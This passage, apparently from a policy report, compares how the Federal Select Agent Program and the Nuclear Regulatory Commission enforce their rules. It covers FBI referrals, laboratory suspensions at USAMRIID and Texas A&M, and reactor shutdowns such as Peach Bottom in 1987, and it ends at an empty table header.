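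Fines have less force against federal laboratories, because the money would move from one part of the government to another. FSAP can refer such a laboratory to the inspector general of the laboratory's own department. CDC both holds select agents and runs half of the programme, so to avoid policing itself, it has the programme's agricultural regulators inspect its laboratories. When CDC's laboratory staff report a possible violation, CDC's regulators pass that on to the agricultural regulators too. From 2013 to 2015, they referred nine entities to them, including one CDC laboratory.

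FSAP has acted against federal laboratories. One of the three entities it suspended in 2015 was federal, as were two of the six that entered corrective action plans. Federal agencies held 15% of registrations at the time, but three federal cases out of nine are too few to show that FSAP is harsher on the government.

The decisions about which cases to refer are better evidence of leniency. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined incidents in which laboratories believed they had killed a pathogen but had not. Researchers kill, or "inactivate", samples so that colleagues can study them without high containment, and an error can expose unprotected people to live bacteria. In 2016, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* found that FSAP had referred such incidents at various laboratories for investigation, but not two 2014 incidents at the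 health department, which CDC is part of.

GAO found that FSAP had no consistent written criteria for handling incidents, even though the health and agriculture departments had agreed in writing to handle them consistently. Without such criteria, nobody outside the programme could tell whether the two cases were less serious than the others or whether officials had been lenient with their own department.

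FSAP has since published its severity spectrum, which lists failure to follow a validated inactivation method as a serious departure. CDC and its agricultural counterpart were already drafting such a policy in early 2016. The spectrum clarifies what FSAP regards as serious, but officials can still decide whether to refer cases short of a suspension.

### What FSAP reports to the FBI

Most FBI notifications concern paperwork. In 2015, 2023 and 2024, the years for which FSAP gave a breakdown, it sent the FBI 46 matters. Of these, 31 were reports that a laboratory had lost a select agent. Another nine involved inventory discrepancies, or agents found outside registered rooms or missing from the inventory. These two groups make up 87% of the total.

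Most of the reported losses were record-keeping errors or samples that staff had sterilised as waste by mistake. The FBI looked into 12 in 2015 and found that every one had one of these two causes. Of the nine in 2024, the laboratory recovered one and FSAP attributed the other eight to record-keeping. The rest of that year's notifications concerned two discoveries of misplaced or unrecorded agents, a trespasser who did not reach any registered space, a former employee associated with a loss, and a suspected phishing email.

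CDC's *Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents or Toxins* covers the start of the programme, from February 2003 to December 2006, when laboratories reported 28 possible losses. In ten of these, a laboratory could not account for vials, and investigators blamed poor record-keeping each time. Officials referred five of those ten, which seemed to involve a breach of the regulations, for possible penalties.

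The FBI has rarely found anything to pursue. It found no criminal intent in the 16 matters from 2015 or the 12 from 2016, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP, 2017). Of the 18 in 2017, FSAP reported that 17 needed no action and one was pending. The exception is 2023, when the FBI considered seven of 16 notifications for criminal investigation. FSAP did not say which seven, or whether any led to charges.

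Record-keeping errors still matter because a laboratory with bad records may be unable to tell a stolen vial from one that somebody used without writing it down. FSAP may order an immediate stop when records are too inaccurate to account for the agents. But the FBI figures mostly measure how well laboratories count their stocks, not how many crimes are suspected.

The number of FBI cases also varies by source. HHS OIG found five referrals to the FBI from CDC's side of the programme in 2015, while FSAP's annual report gave 16 for both sides. The annual report included every reported loss, and HHS OIG may have counted only the cases that CDC recorded as enforcement.

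### How evenly inspectors apply the rules

A laboratory's chance of a sanction depends partly on who inspects it. In CDC's 2015 internal review, *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, laboratories reported that inspectors varied in their skills and approach. In October 2017, GAO similarly reported that gaps in training and staffing could leave inspectors with uneven knowledge of the regulations and different ways of checking compliance. It also reported that FSAP might not be aiming its inspections at the riskiest work. FSAP agreed to assess its inspectors' training and to take more account of risk.

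CDC inspectors also found more when renewal inspections were unannounced, with a median of 22 observations from 2013 to 2015, against 13 for announced ones. But only 11 renewal inspections were unannounced, and on verification visits inspectors found more when the visit was announced. CDC made 9% of its inspections unannounced in 2013 and 2014 and 40% in 2015. Its suspensions rose from none in 2014 to three in 2015, but the discovery of the live anthrax shipments makes it hard to attribute the increase to unannounced inspections.

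Laboratories must inspect themselves annually between FSAP's full inspections, which may come only once every three years. HHS OIG surveyed 24 CDC inspectors about these internal checks for its report *Entities Generally Met Federal Select Agent Program Internal Inspection Requirements* (2018). The inspectors were not a random sample, but they made up more than half of CDC's inspectors at the time. Fifteen said the checks were not always thorough enough. Nearly all said that unclear requirements or insufficient training made the checks harder to carry out or oversee. FSAP's guidance did not specify which of the 22 sections of the regulations a laboratory had to cover. CDC accepted all four of HHS OIG's recommendations, which called for clearer rules and more training.

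Self-reporting has similar weaknesses. From 2013 to 2015, 201 of CDC's 275 entities (73%) reported no thefts, losses or releases. CDC officials told HHS OIG that they worried about laboratories that report nothing for several years, because these may be hiding or missing accidents and may pose more risk than laboratories that report them. Reporting an accident also exposes a laboratory to inspection and referral, so FSAP's sanctions could discourage the reports the program relies on.

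### Partial stops, unnamed laboratories and withdrawals

The annual count of suspensions probably misses some orders to stop work, because the reports have no separate line for immediate actions. A laboratory told to close one room or halt one researcher's work may not appear in the table. The two immediate-action observations in 2025 suggest that such cases are few, but even one would be a noticeable addition to a year with no suspensions.

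FSAP also withholds the names of the laboratories it punishes. After the first annual report, WKYC quoted Richard Ebright, a biosafety expert at Rutgers University, criticising the failure to identify the facilities behind the exposures, losses, suspensions and referrals. A list of laboratories with poor security could help a thief, but secrecy also protects the laboratories' reputations. The NRC, by contrast, publishes the names of most of the companies and hospitals it fines. Without publicity, a referral is a weaker threat than it looks. Outsiders also cannot check whether the same laboratories keep reappearing.

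The largest gap concerns laboratories that leave by choice. From 2015 to 2024, 105 entities withdrew their registrations, many times the number that FSAP is known to have suspended or expelled. To withdraw, a laboratory must prove that it has destroyed its select agents or transferred them to another registered entity, and FSAP may inspect it first. It must apply again to resume the work. In practice, withdrawal ends the work as completely as revocation does, but without a finding against the laboratory.

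Most withdrawals are probably innocent. Of the 27 entities that left in 2015, seven were state or local government laboratories that no longer needed to register because they did only diagnostic work. Others had changed their research, closed a facility or kept only amounts of toxin too small for the rules to cover. All ten entities that withdrew in 2023 and 2024 said they no longer needed to hold or work with select agents.

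The laboratories report these reasons themselves, however, and in 2015 ten of the 27 either gave no reason or did not disclose it. In 2017 FSAP investigated five complaints made through its confidential reporting systems and substantiated one. The laboratory concerned then withdrew and is recorded as a voluntary departure. If even one in ten of the 105 left because they expected a sanction, FSAP's enforcement pushed out more laboratories than the eight that the table shows it suspending.

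## Reactors shut by order and reactors shut by agreement

The NRC has occasionally ordered a running reactor to shut down. More often the owner stops the reactor, and the NRC then decides when it may restart. The best-known order closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987, after operators had slept in the control room.

### Peach Bottom in 1987

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran two large reactors at Peach Bottom, Units 2 and 3, and the NRC had been fining it for years. Gallo (1987), in *Enforcement History*, an internal NRC memo written eight days after the shutdown order, listed six fines:

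| Date | Fine | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| March 1983 | $140,000 | Radiation protection and plant operations |
| June 1983 | $40,000 | Integrity of the reactor containment |
| June 1984 | $30,000 | Heating a reactor too fast, unplanned pressurisation and slow control rods |
| June 1985 | $25,000 | Radiation protection during pipe replacement |
| June 1986 | $200,000 | Withdrawing a control rod out of sequence |
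| February 1987 | $50,000 | Dismissal of an employee engaged in legally protected activities |

The fines came to $485,000. The NRC also sent the company five confirmatory action letters between 1981 and 1986, and in 1984 it ordered a review of the plant's operating procedures.

In June 1985 an NRC inspector at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant saw a reactor operator who appeared to be asleep on duty. The agency met with the company and asked how it would prevent a repeat, but took no enforcement action. A year later, NRC assessors found that the plant's operators were complacent about following procedures and that managers were doing little to improve matters.

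On 24 March 1987 the NRC's regional office received a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room. The allegation reached the company's vice-president for nuclear operations two days later, and he told the plant's managers to suspend anyone who appeared to be asleep on duty and recommend their dismissal. On 31 March the NRC ordered the company to shut Unit 3 within 36 hours and to keep Unit 2, already down for refuelling, out of service.

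The agency acted on initial findings, more than eight months before its investigators finished their report. The NRC reported in *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) that control room staff, including supervisors, had slept or neglected their duties from time to time for at least five months, especially on the night shift. Plant managers either knew and condoned it or should have known. Victor Stello, the NRC's executive director, told the commissioners that operators had also played video games and at times left the control room area unattended (*Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, 1988). In the 1987 order, he called continued operation "an immediate threat to the public health and safety" (quoted in Lochbaum, *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, 2018).

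The danger came from the people running the plant. Philadelphia Electric's chairman told his staff that the problem was some employees' attitudes, and that the plant's condition and their technical skill were sound. The NRC had lost confidence in the company, which is still grounds for immediate action under the agency's enforcement policy.

To reopen, the company needed the NRC's approval for a detailed plan. It submitted one in August 1987, and the agency postponed further review in October. The plan did not address the company's past inability to find its own problems, and it poorly linked the proposed remedies to the causes of those problems, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). The company then put its nuclear work under a separate organisation. Its chairman and its president retired in March 1988, and the NRC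 accepted a revised plan in October 1988. About half of the new managers came from outside the company, according to a memo on a commissioner's March 1989 visit, filed with Stello's paper.

The NRC had no fixed criteria for letting a plant reopen. The GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989) judged the NRC's handling of the restart reasonable but called for such criteria. Once the NRC accepted the company's plan, carrying it out became the main condition for restarting. The company therefore wrote much of what it had to meet, but it couldn't know beforehand what plan the NRC would accept.

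In August 1988 the agency proposed a $1.25 million fine, its largest up to then. It also announced fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 present or former operators, its first civil penalties against individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. Officials considered revoking operators' licences but decided against it. The operators had been candid and their retraining appeared to work, and officials held managers largely responsible for letting the habit spread. The company had already removed the shift superintendents from licensed duties.

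The commissioners voted 3 to 0 in April 1989 to let the plant reopen. Unit 2 restarted on 22 May and Unit 3 on 11 December.

### What the shutdown cost

The shutdown had cost the company about $250 million by the time of the vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* (1989). That total, 200 times the fine, covers plant modifications, replacement power and the company's share of the fine.

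That ratio is rough. Neither reactor had restarted when the newspaper published the figure, so the final cost was probably higher. But the company used the shutdown to replace pipes in Unit 3, a job it had already planned, so it might have spent some of the money anyway. For 1987 alone, the company reported shutdown costs of $58 million, or 46 times the fine.

State officials calculated that replacement power cost $5.85 million in April 1987, the first month of the shutdown. That was twelve times the total of the six earlier fines.

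A shutdown hurts a utility less if its customers pay for the replacement power. Pennsylvania law barred a utility from passing on those costs when unreasonable or imprudent management had caused the outage. Philadelphia Electric said in July 1987 that it would not try to recover them for any period when the NRC's order was the only cause of the outage (Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, 1987). How much the order cost the company therefore depended partly on a state regulator that the NRC did not control.

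NRC staff acknowledged that the cost of the shutdown should already have been a clear warning to the company and other licensees. They still wanted a fine to make it more expensive to let safety deteriorate, and it added about half of one per cent to the company's costs.

Peach Bottom is good evidence that the NRC can stop a plant and that doing so can change a company. Philadelphia Electric kept its old organisation through six fines, but after the order it replaced its top executives and many of the plant's managers. The order may not have been the only cause, since the scandal also embarrassed the company in front of the rest of the industry. But without the order, the company could have kept selling electricity while it argued about its plan.

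### The orders of 1979

On 13 March 1979, the NRC issued shutdown orders for five reactors in the eastern United States: Beaver Valley 1, FitzPatrick, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2. Three Mile Island Alert's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom* describes the 1987 order as the first and only time that the NRC ordered a nuclear power plant to shut down, but the 1979 orders came earlier.

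The engineering firm Stone and Webster had used a faulty method to calculate whether the plants' pipes would survive an earthquake. An earthquake shakes a pipe horizontally and vertically at once. The firm's computer code predicted the load from each motion and added the two with their signs, so a negative load could cancel a positive one. If the loads were +4 and −3, the code would give a total of 1. Adding their sizes gives 7, and newer codes, which take the square root of the sum of the squares, give 5. NRC staff checked early results from a reanalysis of Beaver Valley's piping and found stresses beyond the allowable limits.

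The orders took effect immediately. Surry 1 had 48 hours to reach cold shutdown, and its owner could ask for a hearing only afterwards. But the NRC noted in its orders for Surry that two of the five reactors were already idle, so the orders stopped at most three running reactors. Surry 2 was down for repairs to its steam generators, and Beaver Valley's owner had stopped that reactor on 9 March, the day after discussing the error with NRC staff.

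At least one of these shutdowns, Maine Yankee's, was much shorter than Peach Bottom's. The NRC lifted the order on 24 May, after ten weeks, once the owner had reanalysed and modified the piping. The official who signed the orders told two members of the public that the agency was aware of the economic hardship and was working to avoid unnecessary delay (Denton (1979)). When the chairman of a House energy subcommittee wrote about the decision, the NRC's chairman replied that a plant's ability to shut down safely in an earthquake was an important requirement, and that the agency could not be sure these plants met it (NRC (1979)).

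Two weeks after the orders, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The commissioners debated whether to close the other plants designed by Babcock & Wilcox. TIME's *Nixing Nukes* reported that some people worried about losing so much generating capacity just before the summer peak in demand. In May the NRC ordered the owner of the three Oconee reactors in South Carolina to take short-term measures. The Union of Concerned Scientists (1979) thought this inadequate and petitioned for the immediate shutdown of two of the reactors. Rancho Seco in California, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, shut down while its owner completed similar measures, and the NRC let it resume operation on 27 June.

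Official tallies leave out these post-accident cases. The GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1987) found that the NRC had shut five operating plants in 25 years: four in 1979, counting the two Surry reactors as one plant, and then Peach Bottom. In an April 1987 letter to GAO, the NRC also listed Diablo Canyon in California, whose low-power licence it had suspended in 1981 over earthquake design. On these records, the earlier orders concerned engineering, and Peach Bottom was the first operating plant the NRC ordered to shut down because of how people ran it.

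Critics sometimes give a longer list. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Nuclear Safety Report 2013* (2019) names six facilities that it believes the NRC ordered shut over earthquake protection, including San Onofre in California. But the group's earlier *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope* (Lochbaum, 2006) shows that the owner had already stopped San Onofre Unit 1 for refuelling in February 1982, and that the NRC ordered it in August to meet then-current earthquake standards before restarting the reactor. An order to stay shut can cost the owner as much as an order to shut down, so whether to count San Onofre depends on the purpose of the count.

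The NRC has apparently not ordered a running power reactor to shut since Peach Bottom in 1987. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer who ran the nuclear safety project at the Union of Concerned Scientists, cited no later order when he accused the agency of inconsistency in 2018, though he would have had good reason to. The suspension orders in the NRC's recent annual counts also don't appear to involve power reactors, but those counts cover only some of the years since 1987, so the evidence is only suggestive.

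### Why the owner usually stops first

The NRC told GAO in 1987 that it seldom needed to order a shutdown, because licensees generally shut down on their own once they understood how serious a problem was. It estimated that its regional offices had sent 150 to 200 confirmatory action letters to operating reactors since the start of 1981. Typically, an inspector or the licensee found a problem, the licensee worked out a solution, and the regional office put the agreed steps in a letter. The NRC said licensees complied because they knew an order could quickly follow.

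If talks failed, the agency could also take a formal step short of ordering a shutdown, which was to require a utility to show why its plant should not close. An NRC official told GAO that some utilities shut down at that stage. A "voluntary" shutdown may therefore be a response to the threat of an order.

But the threat does not explain every case. The NRC had not sent a show-cause order to any of the five troubled plants GAO studied, which included Davis-Besse in Ohio and Browns Ferry in Alabama. At four of the five, the owner eventually stopped operations or an accident made it impossible to continue. GAO concluded that the NRC had known of serious safety problems for years without requiring prompt and effective repairs.

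At Browns Ferry, a three-reactor plant owned by the federal Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), NRC inspectors recorded about 650 violations between 1981 and 1984. The NRC fined TVA more than $400,000 and met its managers 13 times during one assessment period. In July 1984 it ordered TVA to carry out its own improvement plan but did not order the plant to close. All three reactors were out of service by March 1985. Unit 2 stayed shut for almost seven years and Unit 3 for almost eleven, and Unit 1 was still shut in 2006.

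TVA's Sequoyah plant in Tennessee shows how much control the NRC can have once an owner has shut down its own reactors. In 1985 the agency told TVA that it would audit whether Sequoyah's safety equipment could survive accident conditions. TVA hired a company to check first, and the results were so bad that it shut both reactors. According to Lochbaum, TVA then tried to limit the repairs to that equipment, but the NRC made it deal with wider management failings too. When TVA refused to bring in another independent reviewer, the NRC sent its own inspectors, who found more than 60 problems in a single system. The reactors did not restart until 1988. The NRC could make these demands because TVA needed its consent to restart, whereas an inspector at a running plant has to justify interrupting it.

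The NRC was much slower to act at Millstone in Connecticut. It had seen warning signs there since the 1980s, but Lochbaum argues that it did little until George Galatis, an engineer at the plant, and a nonprofit group drew public attention to unsafe practices. The NRC's inspector general upheld Galatis's concerns. Two of the plant's reactors went out of service in early 1996 and stayed down for more than two years.

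The table gives Lochbaum's dates for these plants. Only the Peach Bottom outages began with a shutdown order.

| Reactor | Out of service | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom 2 | March 1987 to May 1989 | 2.1 |
| Peach Bottom 3 | March 1987 to December 1989 | 2.7 |
| Browns Ferry 1 | March 1985 to after September 2006 | more than 21 |
| Browns Ferry 2 | September 1984 to May 1991 | 6.7 |
| Browns Ferry 3 | March 1985 to November 1995 | 10.7 |
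| Sequoyah 1 | August 1985 to November 1988 | 3.2 |
| Sequoyah 2 | August 1985 to May 1988 | 2.7 |
| Millstone 2 | February 1996 to May 1999 | 3.2 |
| Millstone 3 | March 1996 to July 1998 | 2.3 |

Lochbaum counted 51 outages of a year or more since 1966, at 41 of the 130 power reactors the government had licensed. He classed 36 of them as "safety restoration", meaning the owner had to fix many accumulated problems rather than one damaged or worn-out component. Apparently only the two at Peach Bottom began with a shutdown order. Lochbaum estimated that the 51 outages lasted nearly 135 reactor-years in total and cost nearly $82 billion in lost revenue, in 2005 dollars. That averages about $1.6 billion per outage.

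The industry rejected Lochbaum's interpretation. Some staff at its trade association called the report "bogus" and "backward-looking", according to *On The UCS Report* (2006), a post on the association's blog, NEI Nuclear Notes. The post cited American reactors' roughly 3,100 years of experience, of which 135 reactor-years is a little over 4%. But the two sides were arguing about different things, because long outages can be rare and still show that a plant had been running in poor condition. Lochbaum also noted that none of the 51 outages had physically harmed the public.

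His list also doesn't show how many of these outages the NRC caused. An owner may shut down a reactor because it fears an order, has discovered how bad its equipment is, or has a reactor that no longer works. In each case, the owner may then need the NRC's agreement to restart. The list is therefore better evidence of the NRC's power over reactors that are already shut down than of its willingness to shut them down.

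The NRC has sometimes yielded even when a reactor was already shut down. In 1984 California's utility regulator ruled that customers would stop paying for San Onofre's Unit 1 unless it returned to service by the end of the year. The owner lobbied the NRC, which let the reactor restart that November although it had not met the 1982 earthquake order. Lochbaum condemned the decision as purely financial and wrote that the NRC's own general counsel had doubted it would survive an appeal in court. If his account is right, the NRC became willing to negotiate an order already in force once the cost of keeping it in place rose.

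### Peach Bottom's sleeping guards

On 27 March 2007, almost exactly twenty years after the first tip, an informant told the NRC that people at Peach Bottom were again sleeping on the job. A contractor's security guards were sleeping in the "ready room", where armed guards wait to respond to intruders. The informant alleged that managers knew.

The NRC wrote to the plant's owner, by then Exelon, to ask whether its guards were attentive. Exelon replied in May that they were. In June a guard told the contractor's managers that he had filmed colleagues asleep, and they told him to stop filming. NRC inspectors found the guards attentive in August. In September a New York television station broadcast the guard's videos, and a week later he was suspended over "trustworthiness concerns".

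In February 2008 the NRC gave Exelon a white finding, the second-lowest of its four severity grades. It did not order either reactor to shut down or reduce power and, according to Lochbaum, fined neither the company nor the guards. The NRC took more than ten months to reach this result, which was far milder than the shutdown it had ordered in 1987, seven days after a tip.

Lochbaum argues that the two cases were essentially the same, because in both of them employees regularly slept on duty and managers tolerated it. He concludes that the NRC must have been either too harsh in one case or too lenient in the other, and he strongly suggests that it was too lenient in 2007.

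The NRC explained that the security plan as a whole had protected the public at all times, even though the sleeping guards had weakened some of its layers and their supervisors had failed to deal with the problem. That is a reasonable ground for treating the cases differently, because control room operators must respond to faults in a running reactor at any moment, while guards in a ready room are one layer of defence against an attack that may never come. The 1987 order also followed six fines and repeated warnings. By 2007 the NRC also had its colour system, under which fines are rare.

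These differences justify a milder sanction, but they don't excuse the NRC's poor investigation. A regulator has little basis for deciding whether to shut down a plant if it can't confirm a true allegation. The NRC at first relied on the company's own answer, and its inspectors later failed to find what a guard had already recorded on video.

### No agreed threshold

Complaints that the NRC is inconsistent predate the case of the guards. In 1987, GAO pointed out that the NRC had not ordered Peach Bottom to shut down in 1985, when an inspector saw a worker asleep in the control room. One sleeping worker is weaker evidence than a five-month pattern, although a closer look in 1985 might have exposed the pattern sooner. GAO also found that, after the 1979 orders, the NRC had similar earthquake concerns about other plants but let them keep running. The Union of Concerned Scientists later made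 the same complaint about Diablo Canyon.

Lochbaum adds two cases from New York. FitzPatrick and Indian Point 3 had the same owner and, he argues, the same management problems. The NRC let Indian Point 3 run until FitzPatrick had restarted in January 1993. It took control of Indian Point 3's restart only after the owner shut that reactor down in February. He concludes that the agency put the owner's generating capacity ahead of safety. The timing is consistent with that conclusion, but he infers the motive from the dates.

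The NRC's head of research told GAO that the agency could not write a "cookbook" for shutdowns, because each plant has its own design, staff and licence conditions. GAO accepted that the final decision must depend on the plant, but it wanted guidelines that would warn utilities which problems could lead to a shutdown. The commissioners disagreed about what counted as an undue risk. At a House hearing in May 1986, one argued that the NRC should have closed Davis-Besse before a series of equipment failures there in June 1985. Another knew of no incident at any American plant in 1985 that had posed an undue risk.

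This disagreement makes it hard to say how often the NRC should have used its power. The agency kept a "watch list" of poorly performing plants, and Lochbaum found that three-quarters of the reactors that spent a year or more on it also had an outage of at least a year. Two reactors at Dresden in Illinois were on the list for seven and a half years without such an outage. Dresden may have made its repairs while running, or perhaps the NRC should have closed it. In 2000 the agency introduced oversight categories that partly meet GAO's request for guidelines, since a reactor in the fifth category has to shut. But NRC officials must still decide when a plant's performance has become unacceptable.

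## Laboratories that lost permission to work

FSAP does not name the laboratories it suspends, so details usually come from journalists, freedom-of-information requests or the laboratories themselves. The best-documented case is the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) at Fort Detrick in Maryland, which FSAP suspended in July 2019. The institute is the military's lead laboratory for medical defence against biological weapons, so the government had good reason to want it open.

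### The flood at Fort Detrick

Fort Detrick's laboratories sent about 30,000 gallons of wastewater a day to a steam sterilisation plant, which heated it to kill any surviving pathogens before releasing it into a river. The plant dated from 1953, and the base still used it because its replacement, which cost more than $30 million, had failed beyond repair in 2016. The basement tanks leaked at the top, and workers tried to keep them no more than half full, according to *Did a Military Lab Spill Anthrax Into Public Waterways?*, an excerpt from Young's 2023 book on laboratory accidents.

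On 17 May 2018, after heavy storms, workers found the basement filling with rainwater and unsterilised laboratory waste. CDC inspectors visited on 21 and 22 May and let the institute resume some research. Three days later an outdoor tank overfilled and sprayed an estimated 2,000 to 3,000 gallons of unsterilised wastewater onto grass near an open storm drain, which empties into a creek that runs through Frederick. A National Cancer Institute employee who worked nearby reported the leak that morning. Maintenance workers checked twice, found no leak and took no further action until the employee sent photographs on 30 May.

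USAMRIID halted its own work with select agents that day. FSAP suspended the institute's registration on 28 June, according to an inspection file that CDC later released with the scope of the suspension redacted. As at most troubled reactors, the owner stopped first and the regulator then controlled the restart. By January 2019 some laboratories were working again under modified procedures, but the maximum-containment (biosafety level 4) laboratories were still waiting for a working wastewater system. FSAP apparently lifted or eased this first suspension early that year, after accepting the institute's repairs.

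### What the inspectors found

With the steam plant out of use, USAMRIID treated its wastewater with chemicals. Its spokeswoman, Caree Vander Linden, told Meghann Myers of Army Times that the change had made work in the containment laboratories much more complex. Inspectors found that, as a result, the institute had changed its rules on protective equipment several times in a year, and staff were breaking the procedures for removing it more often than at earlier inspections.

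FSAP inspected the institute in late March 2019 and again from 3 to 7 June. It called the June visit a "surprise" inspection, although it emailed the institute the evening before and the institute reserved parking spaces for the team. The two reports listed 11 departures from the rules:

| Report | Grade | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| March | Serious, immediate action | A worker repeatedly stepped partway into a room without respiratory protection while colleagues worked on an infected primate |
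| March | Serious | The institute's checks that staff had understood their training did not work |
| March | Moderate | A worker disposed of biohazardous waste without gloves |
| March | Moderate | The institute could not verify that its chemical wastewater system was working as intended |
| March | Low | Written procedures and signs left out instructions on gloves |
| June | Serious, immediate action | Two breaches of containment in July, which the institute reported |
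| June | Serious | Systematic failure to carry out containment procedures, including a door propped open while staff moved waste |
| June | Moderate | Contaminated protective clothing in open bags, in an area not limited to approved staff |
| June | Moderate | An inaccurate inventory of a toxin |
| June | Low | Cracks in laboratory surfaces |
| June | Low, repeated | Signs without the current entry and exit procedures |

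Most of these findings concern people's behavior. The wastewater system is the main exception. The institute had tested the system before use but could not confirm that the bleach kept its strength in storage for up to ten days, that the pump delivered enough of it, or that the final mixture was strong enough. FSAP graded this fault as moderate, less serious than the propped-open door, even though untreated wastewater had caused the previous year's crisis.

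The laboratories kept running for five weeks after the June inspection ended. On 12 July, the day after the second of the two breaches in the table, FSAP told the institute to stop select-agent work in the affected laboratories until it had investigated the causes. Within a week, FSAP had extended the stop to the whole registration. Vander Linden dated the suspension to 18 July, while Maryland's members of Congress dated the cease-and-desist order to 15 July. In August the institute asked CDC to reconsider part of the June report, but the released file does not show which part.

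### Whether anything escaped

The U.S. Army (2020) maintained that the problems had never put employees, the public or the environment at risk, and that "no infectious agents were detected outside of containment areas". The lack of detections is reassuring only if the testing was thorough. After the 2018 spill, the institute did not test the site until 31 May and 1 June, about a week after the tank overflowed, by which time it had rained. It took five swabs and refused for months to tell Young the number. CDC relied on the institute's own results when it called the public health risk negligible.

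The Army also pointed to tests showing that laboratory drains held enough disinfectant to kill anything poured into them. But the institute ran those tests in laboratories where nobody was working and there were no animals. Young herself thinks the risk of infection was probably low, because floodwater would have diluted any surviving organisms. The Army's statement may well be accurate, but five samples taken late are weak evidence that nothing escaped.

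Its assurance about employees is harder to defend. FSAP had concluded in the spring that the worker without respiratory protection suffered a "respiratory occupational exposure to select agent aerosols". Yet in August Vander Linden told Military Times that no employees had been exposed. She may have meant only the lapses that led directly to the suspension, and exposure does not necessarily mean infection. Even so, her statement gave a misleading picture of safety at the institute that year.

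### What stopped, what continued and what it cost

When the order came, the institute's staff were working with the Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause plague and tularaemia, among other agents (WFMD's *USAMRIID To Resume Partial Research At Its Labs*). The suspension paused a study in which researchers planned to infect monkeys with Ebola to test a treatment. It may also have disrupted a $22 million project to develop antibody treatments for four lethal viruses (Mongilio, *Effect of USAMRIID Shutdown on Research at Fort Detrick Unclear*). The Albert Einstein College of Medicine led that project, so the suspension may have affected partners who had broken no rules.

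Research on pathogens outside the select-agent list could continue. The new coronavirus was not on the list when it appeared, so the Army could study it while the suspension was still partly in force.

The Army does not appear to have published a total cost. The best available account comes from David Franz, who commanded the institute in the 1990s, and the journalist Judith Miller. They wrote in March 2020 that the halted research had accounted for about a third of the institute's budget, that the institute had dismissed more than 30 experienced contractors, and that some senior scientists had left in frustration. They argued that years of mismanagement had damaged the institute, so they had no obvious reason to blame everything on the CDC.

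The Pentagon withheld $104 million from USAMRIID and a chemical-defence laboratory at Aberdeen Proving Ground, citing USAMRIID's shutdown and suspected financial mismanagement at both laboratories, according to Roll Call's *Army lab fights coronavirus and its own demons* (2020). About 71% of the money was still on hold in late March 2020. Given the financial concerns, the loss of funding cannot be attributed to the suspension alone, but a suspension may still reduce funders' confidence in a laboratory.

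In November 2019, about four months after the suspension, CDC allowed a limited restart, with CDC and Army leaders approving each set of studies. CDC permitted a little more work with each later visit, according to Mongilio (2020), and restored the full registration on 27 March 2020, just over eight months after suspending it. Some of the institute was disrupted for much longer. In June 2019, inspectors found a laboratory marked as out of use since May 2018.

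### Texas A&M and a laboratory at CDC

CDC suspended Texas A&M University's select-agent research in July 2007. It had inspected the university after the Sunshine Project, a group that monitored research on biological weapons agents, exposed lapses that the university had not reported. The university committed more than a dozen violations, including exposing workers to *Brucella* bacteria and the pathogen that causes Q fever.

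In September 2007 the university offered to pay a $10,000 fine. *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus* (Katsnelson) reported that it agreed to pay $1 million five months later. Most earlier fines had been between about $12,000 and $50,000, though the University of California had paid $450,000 for incorrectly shipping anthrax. The Texas settlement makes up about two-fifths of the $2.4 million in select-agent fines disclosed for 2003 to 2015.

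Elsa Murano, who had been the university's president for six weeks, said it had proposed the sum itself so that other institutions would know what to expect if they fell short. The suspension probably gave the university a more practical motive. CDC was due to reinspect its laboratories the following month, and it had an $18 million federal grant for research on bioterrorism agents. Because the inspector general handled the fine, paying it did not formally restore permission to work. But the university was waiting to reopen its laboratories and had little reason to prolong a dispute over a fine worth less than 6% of that grant.

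One of CDC's own laboratories was suspended from 2007 to 2010, far longer than USAMRIID was. The public learned which laboratory only after an appeal under the Freedom of Information Act. The Washington Times (2016), summarizing USA Today's reporting, attributed the suspension to serious safety violations in work with bioterror pathogens. CDC's laboratories had also faced secret enforcement actions six times. CDC played these down, saying that several involved dead viruses and others concerned where laboratories kept live agents.

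A three-year suspension is evidence that FSAP does not always go easy on the government's own laboratories. But because the suspension was secret, CDC avoided the embarrassment that Texas A&M suffered in the same year. The length of the suspension may also mean that CDC could manage without the laboratory's select-agent work, in which case keeping it shut would have caused little disruption.

### The letters of early 2021

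FSAP suspended two more laboratories within three weeks of each other in 2021. The conservative group Judicial Watch obtained both suspension letters through the Freedom of Information Act, but the government had removed the laboratories' names.

*Suspension of Registration* (Edwin and Taniewski, 2021), a letter dated 19 February, followed an inspection in January. Samuel Edwin and Jacek Taniewski, who directed the health and agricultural sides of FSAP, cited failures under seven sections of the regulations, including security, biosafety, training and records. The laboratory could continue its diagnostic work if it met the conditions for an exemption. As with coronavirus research at Fort Detrick, the rules left some of the most useful work outside the suspension.

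The other laboratory had itself reported inventory discrepancies to the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) in January 2019, October and November 2020, and January 2021. Each time, its responsible official assured FSAP in writing that staff had been retrained. FSAP's *Suspension of Registration* (2021), dated 11 March, concluded that the failures were systemic and ordered the laboratory to stop work at once and count every vial it held. The laboratory had until 11 August to finish the count, rewrite its procedures and retrain its staff, or it might lose its registration permanently. It could appeal, but it had to stay shut during the appeal.

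Together with the two suspensions of USAMRIID, these letters bring the known total of suspensions for 2018 to 2022 to at least four. That raises the minimum rate for the decade to about 0.5 suspensions per 100 entity-years, from the 0.36 that a single suspension would give.

### Five ways the cases differ

The table leaves out USAMRIID's first suspension, because too much of the record is redacted.

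| Laboratory | Who found the fault | Danger | Length of stop | Publicity | Could others do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
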